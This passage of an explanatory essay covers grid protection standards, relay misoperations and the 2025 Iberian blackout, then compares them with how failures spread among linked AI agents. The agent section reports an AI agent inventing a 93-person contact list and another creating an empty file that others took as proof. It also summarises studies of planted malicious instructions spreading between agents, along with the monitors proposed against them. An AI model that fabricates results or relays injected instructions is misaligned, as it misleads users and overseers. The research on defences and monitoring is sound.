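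Owners of plants already in service can claim exemptions from PRC-029 if their hardware can't meet it. NERC's *FERC Orders/Rules 2025* (2025) lists the follow-up that FERC ordered. Within a year of the order taking effect, NERC had to decide whether to allow for the limits of plants that connect through direct-current cables and use choppers, which burn off surplus power while grid voltage is low. It also had to consider that the rules may change in the long gap between choosing a plant's design and putting the plant into service. Eighteen months after the period for requesting exemptions ends, NERC must report how the exemptions affect reliability. A few scattered exempt plants would matter little, but several in one area could all disconnect in the same voltage dip.

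Neither standard covers rooftop solar, which follows separate connection codes. This kind of generation disconnected in Britain in 2019 and in Spain in July 2021, though larger plants also tripped in the Iberian blackout of April 2025.

### Testing relays and counting their mistakes

PRC-005 sets the longest permitted intervals between maintenance checks. These intervals are longer for equipment that continuously checks itself and raises an alarm when it fails.

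| Component | Longest interval |
|---|---|
| Relay without self-monitoring | 6 years |
| Relay with self-monitoring and alarms | 12 years |
| Communication link without monitoring | 4 months |
| Battery that powers the relays (inspection) | 4 months |
| Trip coil, which releases the breaker | 6 years |
| Wiring between relay and breaker | 12 years |

An auditor can compare these intervals with dated maintenance records. Owners may also set their own intervals for large groups of similar components, if no more than 4 percent of the components in each group have a countable failure in a year.

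Under PRC-004, an owner has 120 days after a breaker operates to determine whether its protection misoperated, which means it failed to trip, tripped too slowly or tripped unnecessarily. Once the owner finds the cause, it has 60 days to write a corrective plan or explain why it can't correct the problem.

NERC collects the results and calculates a misoperation rate, which ReliabilityFirst's *2025 RF Misoperation Assessment* (2025) defines as misoperations as a percentage of all protection system operations. The assessment adds that NERC's 2025 State of Reliability Report identified misoperations as an area of concern, because one can make an event much more severe. WECC's *Indicator Dashboard Report Q4 2025* gives 53 misoperations in 1,223 operations in the West in the last quarter of 2025, or 4.3 percent. Jake Bernhagen's *Addressing Misoperations Risk Through Data Quality, Outreach, and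 Collaboration* gives a Midwest rate of nearly 6 percent for 2024, the lowest in six years, and projects a similar rate for 2025.

The misoperation rate can be a misleading measure of risk. Lightning causes many correct operations, so a stormy season lowers the rate even if the number of misoperations stays the same. With 500 more correct operations that quarter, the West's rate would have been 3.1 percent. The rate also counts a needless trip on a quiet night the same as one during an emergency. WECC's *2024 Misoperations Report* (2025) calls misoperations a critical concern because they can cascade into events that lead to load loss.

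Incorrect settings or logic, relay failures and communication failures have long been the leading causes of misoperations on NERC's list. *NERC MISOPS*, an Oak Ridge National Laboratory study for the Department of Energy, found that unnecessary trips were by far the largest category and that most misoperations involved line protection. The large share of unnecessary trips is consistent with the preference for dependability, since a line with two sets of relays has two sources of false trips. The study also found that a significant number of misoperations involved microprocessor relays, which may have hundreds of settings that someone can enter wrongly.

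### Hidden failures

Some relay defects have no effect until something else goes wrong nearby. Engineers call these hidden failures, and they are dangerous because they disconnect more equipment just after the grid has lost some.

In one common protection scheme, the relay at each end of a line can detect faults past the other end, on the next line. To prevent a false trip, the relay nearer such a fault sends a blocking signal to the other. A broken transmitter goes unnoticed in normal operation, because no signal is due, and the line still trips correctly for its own faults. But when a neighbouring line has a fault, the blocking signal is missing and the healthy line trips too.

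Breakers can have hidden defects as well. At 15:59 on 14 August 2003, a relay at the West Akron substation in Ohio signalled a 138-kilovolt breaker to open. The substation had no fault, but so many lines had failed that power was flowing backwards through a transformer. The breaker seems to have been slow, and after a set time the backup protection opened the substation's five remaining 138-kilovolt lines. Thirteen minutes earlier, at Canton Central, another breaker had failed to clear a line fault, and the backup protection disconnected a transformer and briefly opened a 345-kilovolt line. In both cases the backup worked correctly but disconnected healthy equipment.

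Testing relays less often increases this risk. Suppose 0.2 percent of relays develop a hidden defect each year and every test finds it. With a test every six years, a defect lasts three years on average, so about 0.6 percent of relays are defective at any time. If a fault exposes 20 relays, the chance that at least one has a defect is about 11 percent. With a test every twelve years, it is about 21 percent. Self-monitoring relays can avoid this added risk by reporting many internal failures immediately, which is the argument for letting owners test them less often.

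Periodic tests find broken components but not wrong settings. A technician can feed a known voltage and current into a relay and confirm that it trips at its setting, that the signal reaches the breaker and that the battery can power it. The Sammis-Star relay would have passed, since the investigations found that it worked as designed. Finding a wrong setting requires a loadability check under PRC-023 or a new coordination study. PRC-005 also covers equipment only up to the trip coil, so a test under that standard can show that a breaker opens but not that it opens fast enough. Testing can also create a hidden failure if a technician leaves a switch in the test position or loads an old settings file.

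Testing each component separately can also miss defects in how they work together, such as a blocking signal that arrives a few hundredths of a second late. Owners can test a whole scheme by injecting simulated faults at both ends of a line at the same moment, but this covers only the faults they choose to simulate. Reviews of real events are not limited to those faults, but PRC-004 requires a review only after a breaker has operated. In July, NERC (2026) told Texas protection engineers about a yearly report that will analyse misoperations in depth for specialists like them. The first edition is due by the end of 2026.

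## The Iberian blackout of 2025: a collapse that load shedding could not stop

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost their entire grid supply about half a minute after the first large generator trip. Load shedding operated in both countries, and out-of-step relays opened the lines to France. Digital Substation, a trade publication, put the lost load at 25,638 MW in Spain and 5,900 MW in Portugal. Restoration took 16 hours in Spain and 12 in Portugal.

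ENTSO-E appointed a panel of 49 experts from grid operators and regulators, led by engineers from the Austrian and Hungarian operators. According to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), the panel published a factual report on 3 October 2025 and a final report on 20 March 2026. Red Eléctrica's *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025) gives some of the most detailed timings. Red Eléctrica, which operates Spain's transmission grid, is an interested party because it had decided how many power stations should run that day to support voltage, and it switched lines and other equipment in the half hour before the collapse.

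### Why voltage was already hard to control

A high-voltage line both produces and consumes reactive power. The amount it produces depends on its voltage and stays nearly constant, while the amount it consumes rises with the square of the current. For example, a line might produce 60 megavolt-amperes reactive (Mvar, the unit of reactive power) and consume 100 Mvar under heavy load. If the current halves, consumption drops to 25 Mvar, and the line goes from removing 40 Mvar from the grid to adding 35. A surplus of reactive power raises voltage, so lightly loaded lines push voltage up.

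*The 2025 Iberian Blackout* (Bialek, 2026) explains that operators often switch some lines off at night so that the rest carry more current. Spain had done this on a large scale. Rouco (2026) calculated in *The blackout of the Iberian Peninsula on April 28, 2025* that about 35 percent of the 400-kilovolt (kV) network in central and southern Spain was out of service at 9:00 that morning, mostly to hold voltage down.

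Power stations can also absorb surplus reactive power. Spanish rules required conventional stations to adjust their absorption as voltage changed. Wind and solar plants ran at a fixed power factor, absorbing reactive power in proportion to their output whatever the voltage was. A solar plant that halved its output also halved its absorption, even if voltage was rising. Portugal and Great Britain use wind and solar plants to control voltage, but Spain did not. Bialek counted only ten conventional stations supporting voltage in Spain, few of them in the southwest, where most of the wind and solar plants were.

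Power and voltage began to oscillate at 12:03. The first episode, at 0.63 Hz, lasted about five minutes, and Red Eléctrica suspected that a control fault at a solar plant in the province of Badajoz had caused it. The second episode, at 0.2 Hz, started at 12:19 and was a familiar slow swing of Iberian generators against those in eastern Europe. Following an agreed procedure, the Spanish and French operators cut exports from Spain to France and set the direct-current link between the two countries to a constant export of 1,000 MW, while Red Eléctrica reconnected lines inside Spain. The oscillations had pulled voltage down to about 375 kV in places, so Red Eléctrica also disconnected some reactors, the coils that absorb reactive power.

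These steps damped the oscillations but spread a smaller flow over more lines. *Effect of Transmission Line Switching on Damping of Interarea Modes* (2026) concludes that reconnecting 11 lines improved damping but made the later overvoltage worse. By 12:32 the operator had connected about 58 percent of its reactor capacity, according to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026). Staff had to connect the rest by hand and ran out of time. Red Eléctrica had also asked for another gas-fired station in Andalusia, but it could not be ready until 14:00.

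### From the first trip to the collapse

From 12:32:00, large wind and solar plants reduced their output by about 500 MW in less than a minute. According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, net load on local networks also rose by roughly 317 MW, partly because high voltage disconnected rooftop solar panels. Both changes raised voltage on the main grid, and larger plants then began to trip.

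| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | A transformer in Granada trips, disconnecting 355 MW of wind and solar |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW of solar trips at two substations in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | 928 MW of wind and solar trips in five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Iberia starts to lose synchronism with the rest of Europe, and load shedding begins |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France open |
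| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France disconnects and the grid collapses |

When the plants behind the Granada transformer disconnected, the grid lost the 165 Mvar they had been absorbing, and the lines that had carried their 355 MW consumed less reactive power. By Red Eléctrica's figures, voltage at the substation rose from below 418 kV to 424 kV. About 19 seconds later the Badajoz plants tripped, with the same two effects, and the third group followed within about a second. Red Eléctrica could identify only 834 MW in that group, though the fall in frequency suggested a loss of about 1,150 MW. Each loss raised the voltage for the plants that were still running.

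Power from outside also had to make up for each loss. Spain was exporting about 1,500 MW to France at 12:32:00 and importing 3,807 MW by 12:33:19.6. That 5,300 MW swing in 80 seconds, together with the loss of so many generators, widened the difference in voltage phase angle across the Pyrenees until Iberia could no longer stay synchronized with the rest of the European grid.

### Why the shedding plans worked as designed and still failed

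Red Eléctrica's account gives the defence steps in order of frequency.

| Frequency | Step |
|---|---|
| 49.5 Hz | Relays disconnect about 2,000 MW of pumps at hydroelectric storage plants |
| 49.3 Hz | Relays disconnect another 588 MW of pumps |
| 49.0 Hz | Customer disconnection begins, including 1,402 MW connected directly to the transmission grid |
| 48.46 Hz | The alternating-current lines to France open |
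| 47.79 Hz | A nuclear unit trips, and three more nuclear units and two gas-fired units follow within a second |

The load-shedding plans allowed for a shortage of this size. Imports over the alternating-current lines peaked at 4,609 MW, about 15 percent of the load that the two countries eventually lost, and the European schedule calls for disconnecting up to 45 percent of load by 48.0 Hz. The pumps and the large customers alone came to almost 4,000 MW. If the remaining generators had stayed connected, load shedding could probably have balanced the island, as it did after a similar separation in July 2021.

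The first problem was that the load shedding relays responded to low frequency, which came late in this collapse. While Iberia was synchronised with the rest of Europe, generators elsewhere covered the missing power and frequency barely moved. Voltage had been rising for more than a minute before frequency fell far enough to trigger any shedding relay. By then, large plants totalling about 2,000 MW had tripped and Iberia was losing synchronism.

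Load shedding then made the voltage problem worse, because disconnecting customers and pumps removed the reactive power they absorbed and reduced the amount consumed by the lines supplying them. According to Red Eléctrica, the disconnections spread high voltage from the south, where the plants had tripped, to the northern half of the country. More generators tripped on high voltage, frequency fell further, and the relays disconnected more load. The same thing had happened on a smaller scale in July 2021.

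The direct-current link worsened the island's power shortage by continuing to export 1,000 MW to France, because it was still in the constant-power mode that the operators had chosen to damp the oscillations. These exports cancelled nearly two-fifths of the relief from shedding the pumps. Red Eléctrica states that the link had no frequency control because the French operator had declined it at the design stage.

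The panel's simulations, as Power Magazine summarises them, showed that Iberia would have lost synchronism with the rest of Europe even with more inertia, because the generator trips weakened the connection too quickly. Red Eléctrica argued that a slower fall in frequency would not have helped while voltage kept disconnecting generators, and UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) also rejects low inertia as the cause. The panel concluded that the load-shedding plans in Spain and Portugal met the applicable requirements.

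### What separation achieved

The out-of-step relays opened the lines to France about two seconds after Iberia began to lose synchronism. A small area of southwest France had a very brief disruption, and ENTSO-E found no significant disturbance in the rest of Europe. Relays at the Moroccan end of the link across the Strait of Gibraltar also disconnected it because of low frequency. This cut Spain's imports by 314 MW but kept Morocco's grid running.

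The separation also helped Spain to restart, because the French and Moroccan grids had survived and could supply power. Engineers tried to rebuild the Spanish grid from black-start units, but several attempts failed, in regions including Galicia and Andalusia, and neighbouring zones had to re-energise those regions. Portugal reconnected to the continental grid through Spain at 18:36.

Relays did not isolate southwestern Spain from the rest of the peninsula, and Red Eléctrica argued that they could not have. It said that the grid there has many parallel paths, and that nobody could have known in advance which substations would be affected or whether the remaining part of the grid would have enough generation. As the grid operator, Red Eléctrica has an interest in this conclusion, but a planned boundary does need a predictable balance between generation and demand on each side.

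### Plants that tripped too early

Spain allowed voltage on its 400-kV grid to reach 435 kV, while Portugal's upper limit was 420 kV. Spanish generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on when they came into service. The margin between the operator's limit and the voltage at which a plant could lawfully disconnect was therefore zero for some plants and 5 kV for others. Red Eléctrica itself recommended a margin of more than 2 percent, or almost 9 kV, for measurement errors.

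Some plants disconnected below even these limits. The panel found that many protection settings differed from the requirements or did not suit the grid's needs, and that some plants tripped instantly, with no delay to let a brief spike pass. Red Eléctrica described the Granada trip as incorrect because voltage on the main grid was within the permitted range. It also listed a solar plant in Cáceres whose owner reported a voltage below 253 kV, the level that plants on the 220-kV network must withstand for an hour.

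One reason is that the rules set limits at the point where a plant joins the grid, while some relays measured voltage inside the plant's own network. The transformer between the two has taps that adjust its voltage ratio, but they move slowly. Suppose the taps are set to give 230 kV inside the plant when the main grid is at 385 kV, as it might have been during the oscillations. If the grid recovers to 418 kV before the taps move, voltage inside the plant reaches almost 250 kV, above the 245 kV upper limit for the 220-kV network, although the main grid is well within its own limit. Red Eléctrica inferred that this had happened at Granada and Badajoz.

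The evidence on Badajoz is less clear. Citing the panel's factual report, Modern Power Systems put the 400-kV grid at 435.4 kV at the time of one of the two trips, just over the limit, though the loss of the generators may already have affected the measurement. The factual report gave no cause for either trip. A ride-through requirement on the whole plant, like the kind FERC approved in July 2025, would apply wherever the relay takes its reading.

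### The operator and the generators disagree

Red Eléctrica blamed the blackout mostly on power stations. It found that conventional stations had absorbed less reactive power than the rules required, especially in the south and centre. Wind, solar and similar plants had missed their power-factor requirements in about 22 percent of cases. It also counted about a dozen separate failures, while the N-1 criterion requires a grid to withstand only one.

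The companies that own the power stations blame Red Eléctrica. A report for the utilities' association aelēc found that the operator had too little capacity to absorb reactive power and had managed the grid poorly, according to Strategic Energy's *"The blackout could have been prevented," states the latest aelėc report* (2025). Rouco reached a similar conclusion in a study commissioned by two large utilities, Endesa and Iberdrola. He and his colleagues simulated how much generation could disconnect before voltage at the Carmona substation, near Seville, rose uncontrollably.

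| Case | Margin before collapse |
|---|---|
| Grid as it was at 12:30 | 1,268 MW |
| With the five gas-fired units that ran in Andalusia on 30 April | 2,758 MW |
| Without the operator's line and reactor switching after 12:00 | 2,964 MW |

The three groups of trips removed 2,010 MW by the panel's count, so either change would have been enough in this model. The second change is a doubtful remedy because the operator switched the lines to damp oscillations that could themselves have become dangerous. The first is more convincing. Rouco notes that Andalusia's minimum number of gas-fired units has changed significantly since the blackout. His study is preliminary, though, and uses data that the two utilities supplied.

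A Spanish government report in June 2025 faulted both the operator's planning and the power stations' voltage control (Flin, 2025, *Spanish government reports on cause of Iberian blackout*). Spain could have had both problems, with too few stations supporting voltage and those stations doing less than they should. The expert panel found that several large conventional generators met their reactive-power targets less than 75 percent of the time. It also found that the rules did not specify how fast generators should respond and imposed no financial consequence if they fell short.

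After the final report, Red Eléctrica declared that it "did not fail" and that the panel had found no breach on its part that could have caused the blackout. That is weak support for its position, because the panel's task was technical and ENTSO-E had left liability to the national authorities.

### What the panel recommended

The panel made three main recommendations on defence plans:

- Load-shedding schemes should take account of local generation, for example by blocking a relay when its feeder is exporting power.
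- Plans should detect and respond to rapid voltage changes and oscillations before the existing measures fail.
- Operators should be able to see power flows on individual feeders in real time, and should hold regular joint drills with local network companies and generators. The drills should also test whether each company can deliver standardised data within 24 hours of a major event.

Blocking relays on exporting feeders would prevent a scheme from disconnecting more generation than load. It would not solve the voltage problem, because disconnecting a feeder with net demand still leaves the lines more lightly loaded. The recommendation on rapid voltage changes addresses the cause, but it is the hardest to turn into a relay setting. A scheme that stopped shedding load whenever voltage was high would let frequency fall. Connecting reactors automatically seems more promising, since this lowers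 voltage without disconnecting anyone. The panel recommended it in its advice on voltage control, along with a return to the European operating range of 380 to 420 kV.

The panel also wanted operators to investigate every unexpected generator trip, even on ordinary days. This resembles the review that PRC-004 already requires in North America after a breaker operates, and it could reveal a wrong setting before an emergency. Rooftop solar is harder to check. pv magazine reported that local network companies had no actual production data for generators below 1 MW, which hampered the investigation of the blackout.

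The panel called its recommendations "voluntary in nature", and checking whether anyone follows them is outside its mandate. Spain had already revised one operating procedure on 12 June 2025, before the final report, so that renewable plants could help control voltage, according to an industry statement that Strategic Energy published. Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026) reports that Red Eléctrica claimed in March 2026 that many of the panel's recommendations were already in place or on the way in Spain. These known changes mainly affect voltage control, and load shedding in Europe still depends on frequency. The risk extends beyond Iberia, since Balkan Green Energy News reported in April 2026 that ENTSO-E had also traced a blackout in North Macedonia to overvoltage.

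### A rule designed for a different failure

Under the European scale for classifying incidents, high voltage is a violation only after 30 seconds. Spain's voltage was above 1.1 times its normal value for 16 seconds, so the overvoltage that brought down the grid did not count as a voltage violation, according to the section of the final report that gruizlegal (2026) reproduces in *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)*. The earlier oscillations did not breach any of the scale's criteria either.

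The North American test could miss the same danger. It allows a moderately high ratio of voltage to frequency for up to 45 seconds, longer than the whole Iberian cascade took, and PRC-006-5 does not require planners to simulate generators tripping on overvoltage.

Disconnecting customers helped in Britain in 2019, but it made matters worse in Iberia, where high voltage was causing the loss of generation. A containment rule designed for one kind of failure can worsen another. An inspector would have found that the Iberian shedding relays met their required settings. To find the weakness, a planner would have had to simulate a rise in voltage, using the settings at which each plant would actually disconnect.

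## How failures spread between AI agents, and what could trigger a limit

Companies now run linked groups of agents in which one agent's output becomes another's input. At an insurer, one agent might sort incoming claims, another assess them and another draft letters to customers. The software frameworks for building these groups differ mostly in which agents read which messages. In a chain, each agent hands its work to the next. In a star, a coordinating agent assigns tasks and collects results, and the other agents communicate only with it. In a mesh, every agent reads every message. Agents may also share files, a memory store or a paid online service.

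Any of these links can carry a mistake. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) imagine an employee who asks a company chatbot for a flight to Sydney. The chatbot sends a booking agent a short written request that omits the departure airport and the cabin class. The booking agent fills the gaps with its usual assumptions and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. Both agents finish their tasks without reporting an error.

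### False statements, retries and malicious instructions

A false statement spreads when the receiving agent treats it as a valid input. Reid and colleagues list several conditions that make this more likely. Agents often exchange free text, which leaves more room for a plausible mistake than a form with fixed fields. Often no agent checks the final result against the original task. Agents may also run on the same language model and make the same mistakes. In a comparison of more than 350 models that the report cites, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. Agreement between agents is therefore weaker evidence that an answer is correct than it would be if their errors were independent.

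In the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a digital workspace, an agent running on OpenAI's o3 model invented a contact list of 93 people in mid-2025. When it asked another agent to look up the list, that agent created an empty file with a matching name, and others took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for the list over four days, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist. The false belief passed through a shared folder, so a monitor that read only messages could have missed it. It also spread even though the agents ran on different companies' models.

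Retries spread a failure through a shared service. An agent that gets no answer usually asks again, and if the service is overloaded, the repeated requests add to the load. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (2026) describes how a brief surge in demand can start this loop, which then sustains the overload by itself. Switching to a backup can move the overload to the backup. *ContinuityBench* (2026) considers 100 simultaneous requests that move from a failed model provider to one that accepts 15 a minute. The backup refuses most of them, and if the refused requests all wait the same fixed time, they return together.

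Language models make overload from retries worse because a server may keep working on a request after the caller has given up. In experiments reported in *Cancellation Is Not Enough* (2026), an overloaded server stopped delivering any answers when callers retried, but recovered when they did not. Cancelling abandoned requests improved delivery but did not restore service in any run. By the time a cancellation arrived, about a quarter to a half of the work was already on the processors and could not be stopped. Of the ways agents can fail together, this is the closest to a frequency collapse, because automatic retries worsen the server's overload just as generators that trip on low frequency worsen a power shortage.

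Malicious instructions spread when someone plants them in text that an agent reads, and the agent passes them on. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) adds that an agent can do harm without following the instructions, if it works normally with what a compromised agent has written in a shared place. Defences on individual agents don't address that. Spread can be very uneven. When *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) traced planted text through a population of agents, the three largest spreaders passed it directly to 19, 16 and 12 others, while most agents passed it to few or none.

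### Experiments with planted errors

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, tested six widely used frameworks (two chains, two stars and two meshes) with teams of three or four agents. They gave the first or coordinating agent a plausible but outdated notice about a data source that had moved, and counted how many agents then repeated or relied on it. Every agent did so in five frameworks, and an average of 89 percent did in LangChain, one of the two chains. Some teams included a reviewer, which did not reliably stop the spread.

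The effect of network shape depended on where the error entered. In both star networks, the infection rate was 100 percent when the researchers planted the error at the hub. When they planted it at an outer agent, the rate was 15.9 percent in CrewAI and 9.7 percent in LangGraph. The researchers also argued that late correction is harder, but they gave little evidence for this. Agents had produced 3.9 rounds of contaminated work when correction came at step six and 1.0 when it came at step two, but that difference mostly reflects how long the researchers waited.

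The infection rates of 100 percent also need some caution, because the notice was in an agent's standing instructions, which language models learn to follow. A false claim seems much more likely to spread when it looks official. When Xie and colleagues put one into an ordinary message, it reached the final result in less than 12 percent of runs in every setting except one, where it did so in 46.7 percent. When they presented such a claim in credible workplace language, it reached the final result in 77 to 100 percent of runs in five frameworks and 32 to 52 percent in CrewAI.

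The proposed defence checks messages between agents by splitting each one into single claims and comparing them with a record of confirmed claims. It blocks claims that contradict the record and returns them to the sender for correction. Depending on the mode, it either passes on uncertain claims with a warning label or checks them against outside evidence. The table gives averages for three frameworks, along with the number of tokens used (the units of text that providers use to measure usage).

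| Defence | Runs that kept the false claim out | Runs with a usable, correct result | Tokens per usable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent rereads its own message | 32% | 32% | 12,749 |
| Filter on whole messages | 79% | 11% | 19,902 |
| Filter on which agent may act next | 76% | 16% | 13,323 |
| Claim-level defence, fast mode | 89% | 88% | 21,227 |
| Claim-level defence, balanced mode | 93% | 91% | 30,844 |
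| Claim-level defence, strict mode | 94% | 93% | 57,610 |

The two filters kept the false claim out of about three-quarters of runs but rarely left a usable result, like a load-shedding scheme that saves the grid by disconnecting most of its customers. The claim-level defence did much better, though its strict mode used almost three times as many tokens as its fast mode for a gain of five percentage points. Detection without blocking was nearly useless, with 3.1 percent of runs staying free of the claim, against 2.2 percent with no defence.

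The averages include some weak results. In LangGraph, the fast mode blocked only 58 percent of one type of disguised claim, and no mode blocked more than 77 percent of another. The checks also relied on a knowledge base that the researchers had built for the purpose, but a company will rarely have a correct reference for everything its agents say.

Other experiments are less alarming. Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, ran 500 chains of two or three agents on subjects such as the Roman Empire, DNA and vaccines. They planted no errors in these runs and scored the unsupported claims the models produced themselves. In the three-agent chains, the score fell from 0.422 at the first agent to 0.272 at the last, so later agents removed more errors than they added. Factual accuracy fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769, perhaps because repeated rewriting also loses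 correct details.

In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave faulty information to teams of agents answering questions that required facts from several Wikipedia articles. They tested six workflows with three Qwen language models. When all the agents that read the shared task input received the same faulty text, average accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points. When only one of them received it, accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 points. In one of the worst cases, a mesh team's accuracy fell from 38 to 8 percent, but a team that starts at 38 percent is hardly typical of systems that a company would rely on.

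These results fit together if errors spread mainly when the receiving agents can't check them. An agent can use its training to correct a mistake about DNA, but it has no independent knowledge of where a company moved its data. The experiments differ in too many other ways to prove this. Yu's result also suggests that a bad source read by every agent can do more damage than an error passed from one agent to the next. Similarly, the relays with long backup zones in 2003 failed in the same way because their owners had set them alike.

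### A simple growth model

Suppose each faulty output corrupts an average of R others at the next step. One faulty output then leads to an average of Rⁿ new ones at step n. At the tenth step, that is about 58 if R is 1.5. If R is 0.9, it is about 0.35, and the error is dying out. The totals over all ten steps, including the original, are about 171 and 7. When R is below 1, the expected total can't exceed 1/(1 − R), which is 10 for R = 0.9.

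*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* calculates R as the number of agents that read each message multiplied by the chance that a reader adopts the error and passes it on. With ten readers and a 15 percent chance for each, R is 1.5. A control would then have to stop more than a third of these transmissions to bring R below 1, and stopping 40 percent would bring it to 0.9. Doubling the number of readers doubles R, so a company could lose the benefit of a more resistant model by moving its agents from a chain to a group chat, where more agents read each message.

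As in load shedding, delay matters because the problem gets worse before the response takes effect. Suppose each faulty output leads to an average of 1.5 more in the next step (R = 1.5), and an alarm sounds when at least ten appear in one step. Starting from one faulty output, the alarm sounds at step six, when there are about 11. If a limit takes two more steps to work, there are about 26 by then.

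Xie and colleagues use a more detailed version, in which an error grows if

β × ρ > δ

Here β is the chance that one agent's output makes a reader adopt the error in a round, and δ is the share of affected agents that drop it again. ρ depends on the network's shape and is larger when agents read more of each other's output. It equals the number of other agents in a mesh and is about 1.73 in a star of four agents. For an undefended star the fitted values were β = 0.42 and δ = 0.08, so βρ was 0.73 and the error grew by about 65 percent a round. The fast defence reduced β to 0.07, and average adoption at the end fell from 80 to 18 percent. But δ was then close to zero, so by the same formula the error was still growing by about 12 percent a round and might have spread much further in a longer run.

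The formula also fails for a one-way chain, where no agent can receive its own error back, so ρ is zero and the formula predicts no growth. But when the researchers tested a five-agent chain with a harmless codeword, the share of agents repeating it reached 92 percent. Each output has only one reader, so R can't exceed 1, but if R is just below 1, most errors still reach the end of the chain. If the last agent makes the payment or changes the database, an error that reaches it is enough to do the damage. Xie and colleagues call their indicator a heuristic, not a calibrated predictor of risk.

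*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) concludes that engineers must estimate R for each deployment rather than take it from a benchmark. The estimate also depends on when it is made. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, R fell below 1 as uninfected agents ran out, so a low R can mean either that a control is working or that nearly every agent already has the error. Yu and colleagues show that measurements on single agents can help predict how strongly errors will affect different set-ups. Using about 100 paired measurements per agent, their method ranked the set-ups with a correlation of 0.84, against 0.47 for a simpler statistical fit. Planners could use such a method much as grid planners use simulations, but neither provides a live measurement that could trigger a relay.

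### Candidate trip signals

Frequency is an unusually good trip signal because it is a single physical quantity that every relay can measure directly, without relying on messages or reports from others, and engineers know its safe range. No signal for AI agents has all these properties.

| Trip signal | Who can measure it locally | What can distort it | Known safe range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | Each tool or service, but only for failed calls | Wrong answers count as successes | No, it varies with the task |
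| Message volume | The system that carries the messages | Longer messages, shared files | No, it varies with the workload |
| Spending per minute | The provider that bills for it | Several accounts or providers | Only a budget that someone has chosen |
| Retries | The service receiving them | Reworded requests that look new | Yes, close to the service's capacity |
| Outputs derived from a flagged source | Nobody, because it needs records from every agent | Missing records, paraphrase | Zero in principle, after someone has flagged the source |

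**Error rate** is hard to use as a trigger, though it seems the most direct one, because a tool can count only calls that fail technically. In the AI Village, the agent created the empty file without a technical error. To count wrong answers, an operator needs a judge, usually another language model, and the judge can be wrong too. The small model that sorted claims in the defence by Xie and colleagues agreed with human labels only about 71 percent of the time. The normal rate of technical failures also varies widely. A coding agent may fail tests all day while making good progress, and it could lower its error rate by avoiding the tests.

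**Message volume** is easy to count but hard to interpret. An error can pass down a chain of four agents without any more messages than correct work would take. A sudden rise may mean that agents are stuck in a loop, or that they are working on a difficult task. A threshold on volume would also push agents, or their designers, towards fewer and longer messages.

**Spending per minute** is harder to fake than an agent's own reports because the provider meters it independently. This makes it useful against runaway loops, and a company can set the threshold from its budget without knowing what might cause a rise. But a limit based on budget doesn't measure whether the work is safe. An agent that deletes a database may spend almost nothing, and one whose owner spreads its work over several providers may stay below the limit at each.

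The retry rate is the closest equivalent to grid frequency, though it reveals only overload. *RetryGuard* (2025) calculates that the rate jumps sharply when original requests reach a service's capacity. Any threshold between 0.95 and 1.1 on its normalised scale marks the change, so a small error in the setting matters little. That analysis covers cloud applications in general, but agents can rephrase a failed request, and the service may then count it as a new one. A model server also needs to count the unfinished work from abandoned calls, or it will underestimate its load.

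The number of **outputs derived from a flagged source** measures the spread directly, unlike the other signals. Xie and colleagues keep a record that traces each claim to its origin, which makes this count possible. Someone still has to discover that the source is bad, and by then many outputs may already depend on it. The record also misses anything that bypasses it, such as the empty file in the AI Village. Reid and colleagues suggest tagging shared files with who created them and on what evidence, which would help if the agents can't write the tags themselves.

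A monitor could also look for the pattern of a cascade without knowing which statement is false. In *CASPIAN*, Venkatesh, Isbarov and colleagues (2026) estimate how much each agent's activity helps predict another's, across messages, memory, tools and actions. Their system raises an alarm when this influence grows and its different routes start to reinforce each other. They argue that agents can look normal individually while the whole system is failing. Unlike a frequency relay, their monitor needs logs from every agent, so an auditor would have to check both that the logs are complete and that the alarm works.

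### Grids needed several signals too

Grids have never been able to rely on frequency alone, so comparing them with AI agents doesn't require one perfect signal for agents. Frequency relays don't act on overvoltage, which brought down the Iberian grid. Protection engineers also use current, impedance, phase angle and rate of change of frequency, but some of these have triggered relays wrongly, as impedance did on the Sammis-Star line and rate of change of frequency did in Britain in 2019. Safe ranges can also be a matter of policy. Spain and Portugal set different voltage limits, so it is less odd for a company to choose its own spending limit for agents.

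This is a good reply, and it supports using several agent signals, each for a particular failure, but grid and agent readings still arise differently. The relays in Ohio and Britain measured correctly but misidentified the problem, and describing a line's voltage differently doesn't change it. An agent's own log can be incomplete or wrong. A rule-writer would therefore do better to rely on counts kept outside the agents, such as a provider's bill or a service's queue. Those counts work well for detecting overload and runaway spending, but do little to detect false statements.

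Some relay schemes trip only when two out of three signals agree. This rule would help less with AI agents than it does on a grid, because it works when errors in the signals are independent. Message volume, spending and retries all tend to rise in a busy hour, and all may stay flat while a false statement passes from agent to agent.

For false statements, testing in advance looks more practical than waiting for a live signal to trip a limit. An auditor could plant a harmless codeword, as Xie and colleagues did to fit their model, and measure how many agents repeat it. This would resemble the simulation NERC requires of grid planners, with the codeword as the design disturbance. The test would only roughly show how false claims spread, because agents copy a meaningless codeword exactly but paraphrase a false claim, and a reviewer would find nothing in the codeword to correct.

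The response also has to suit the failure. In Iberia, for example, shedding load pushed voltage higher. A limit on message volume that trips during a long argument between agents may silence the one correcting the error. In the chains that Jamshidi and colleagues tested, stopping after the first agent would have left the unsupported-claim score at 0.422 instead of 0.272.

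## Circuit breakers for AI agents

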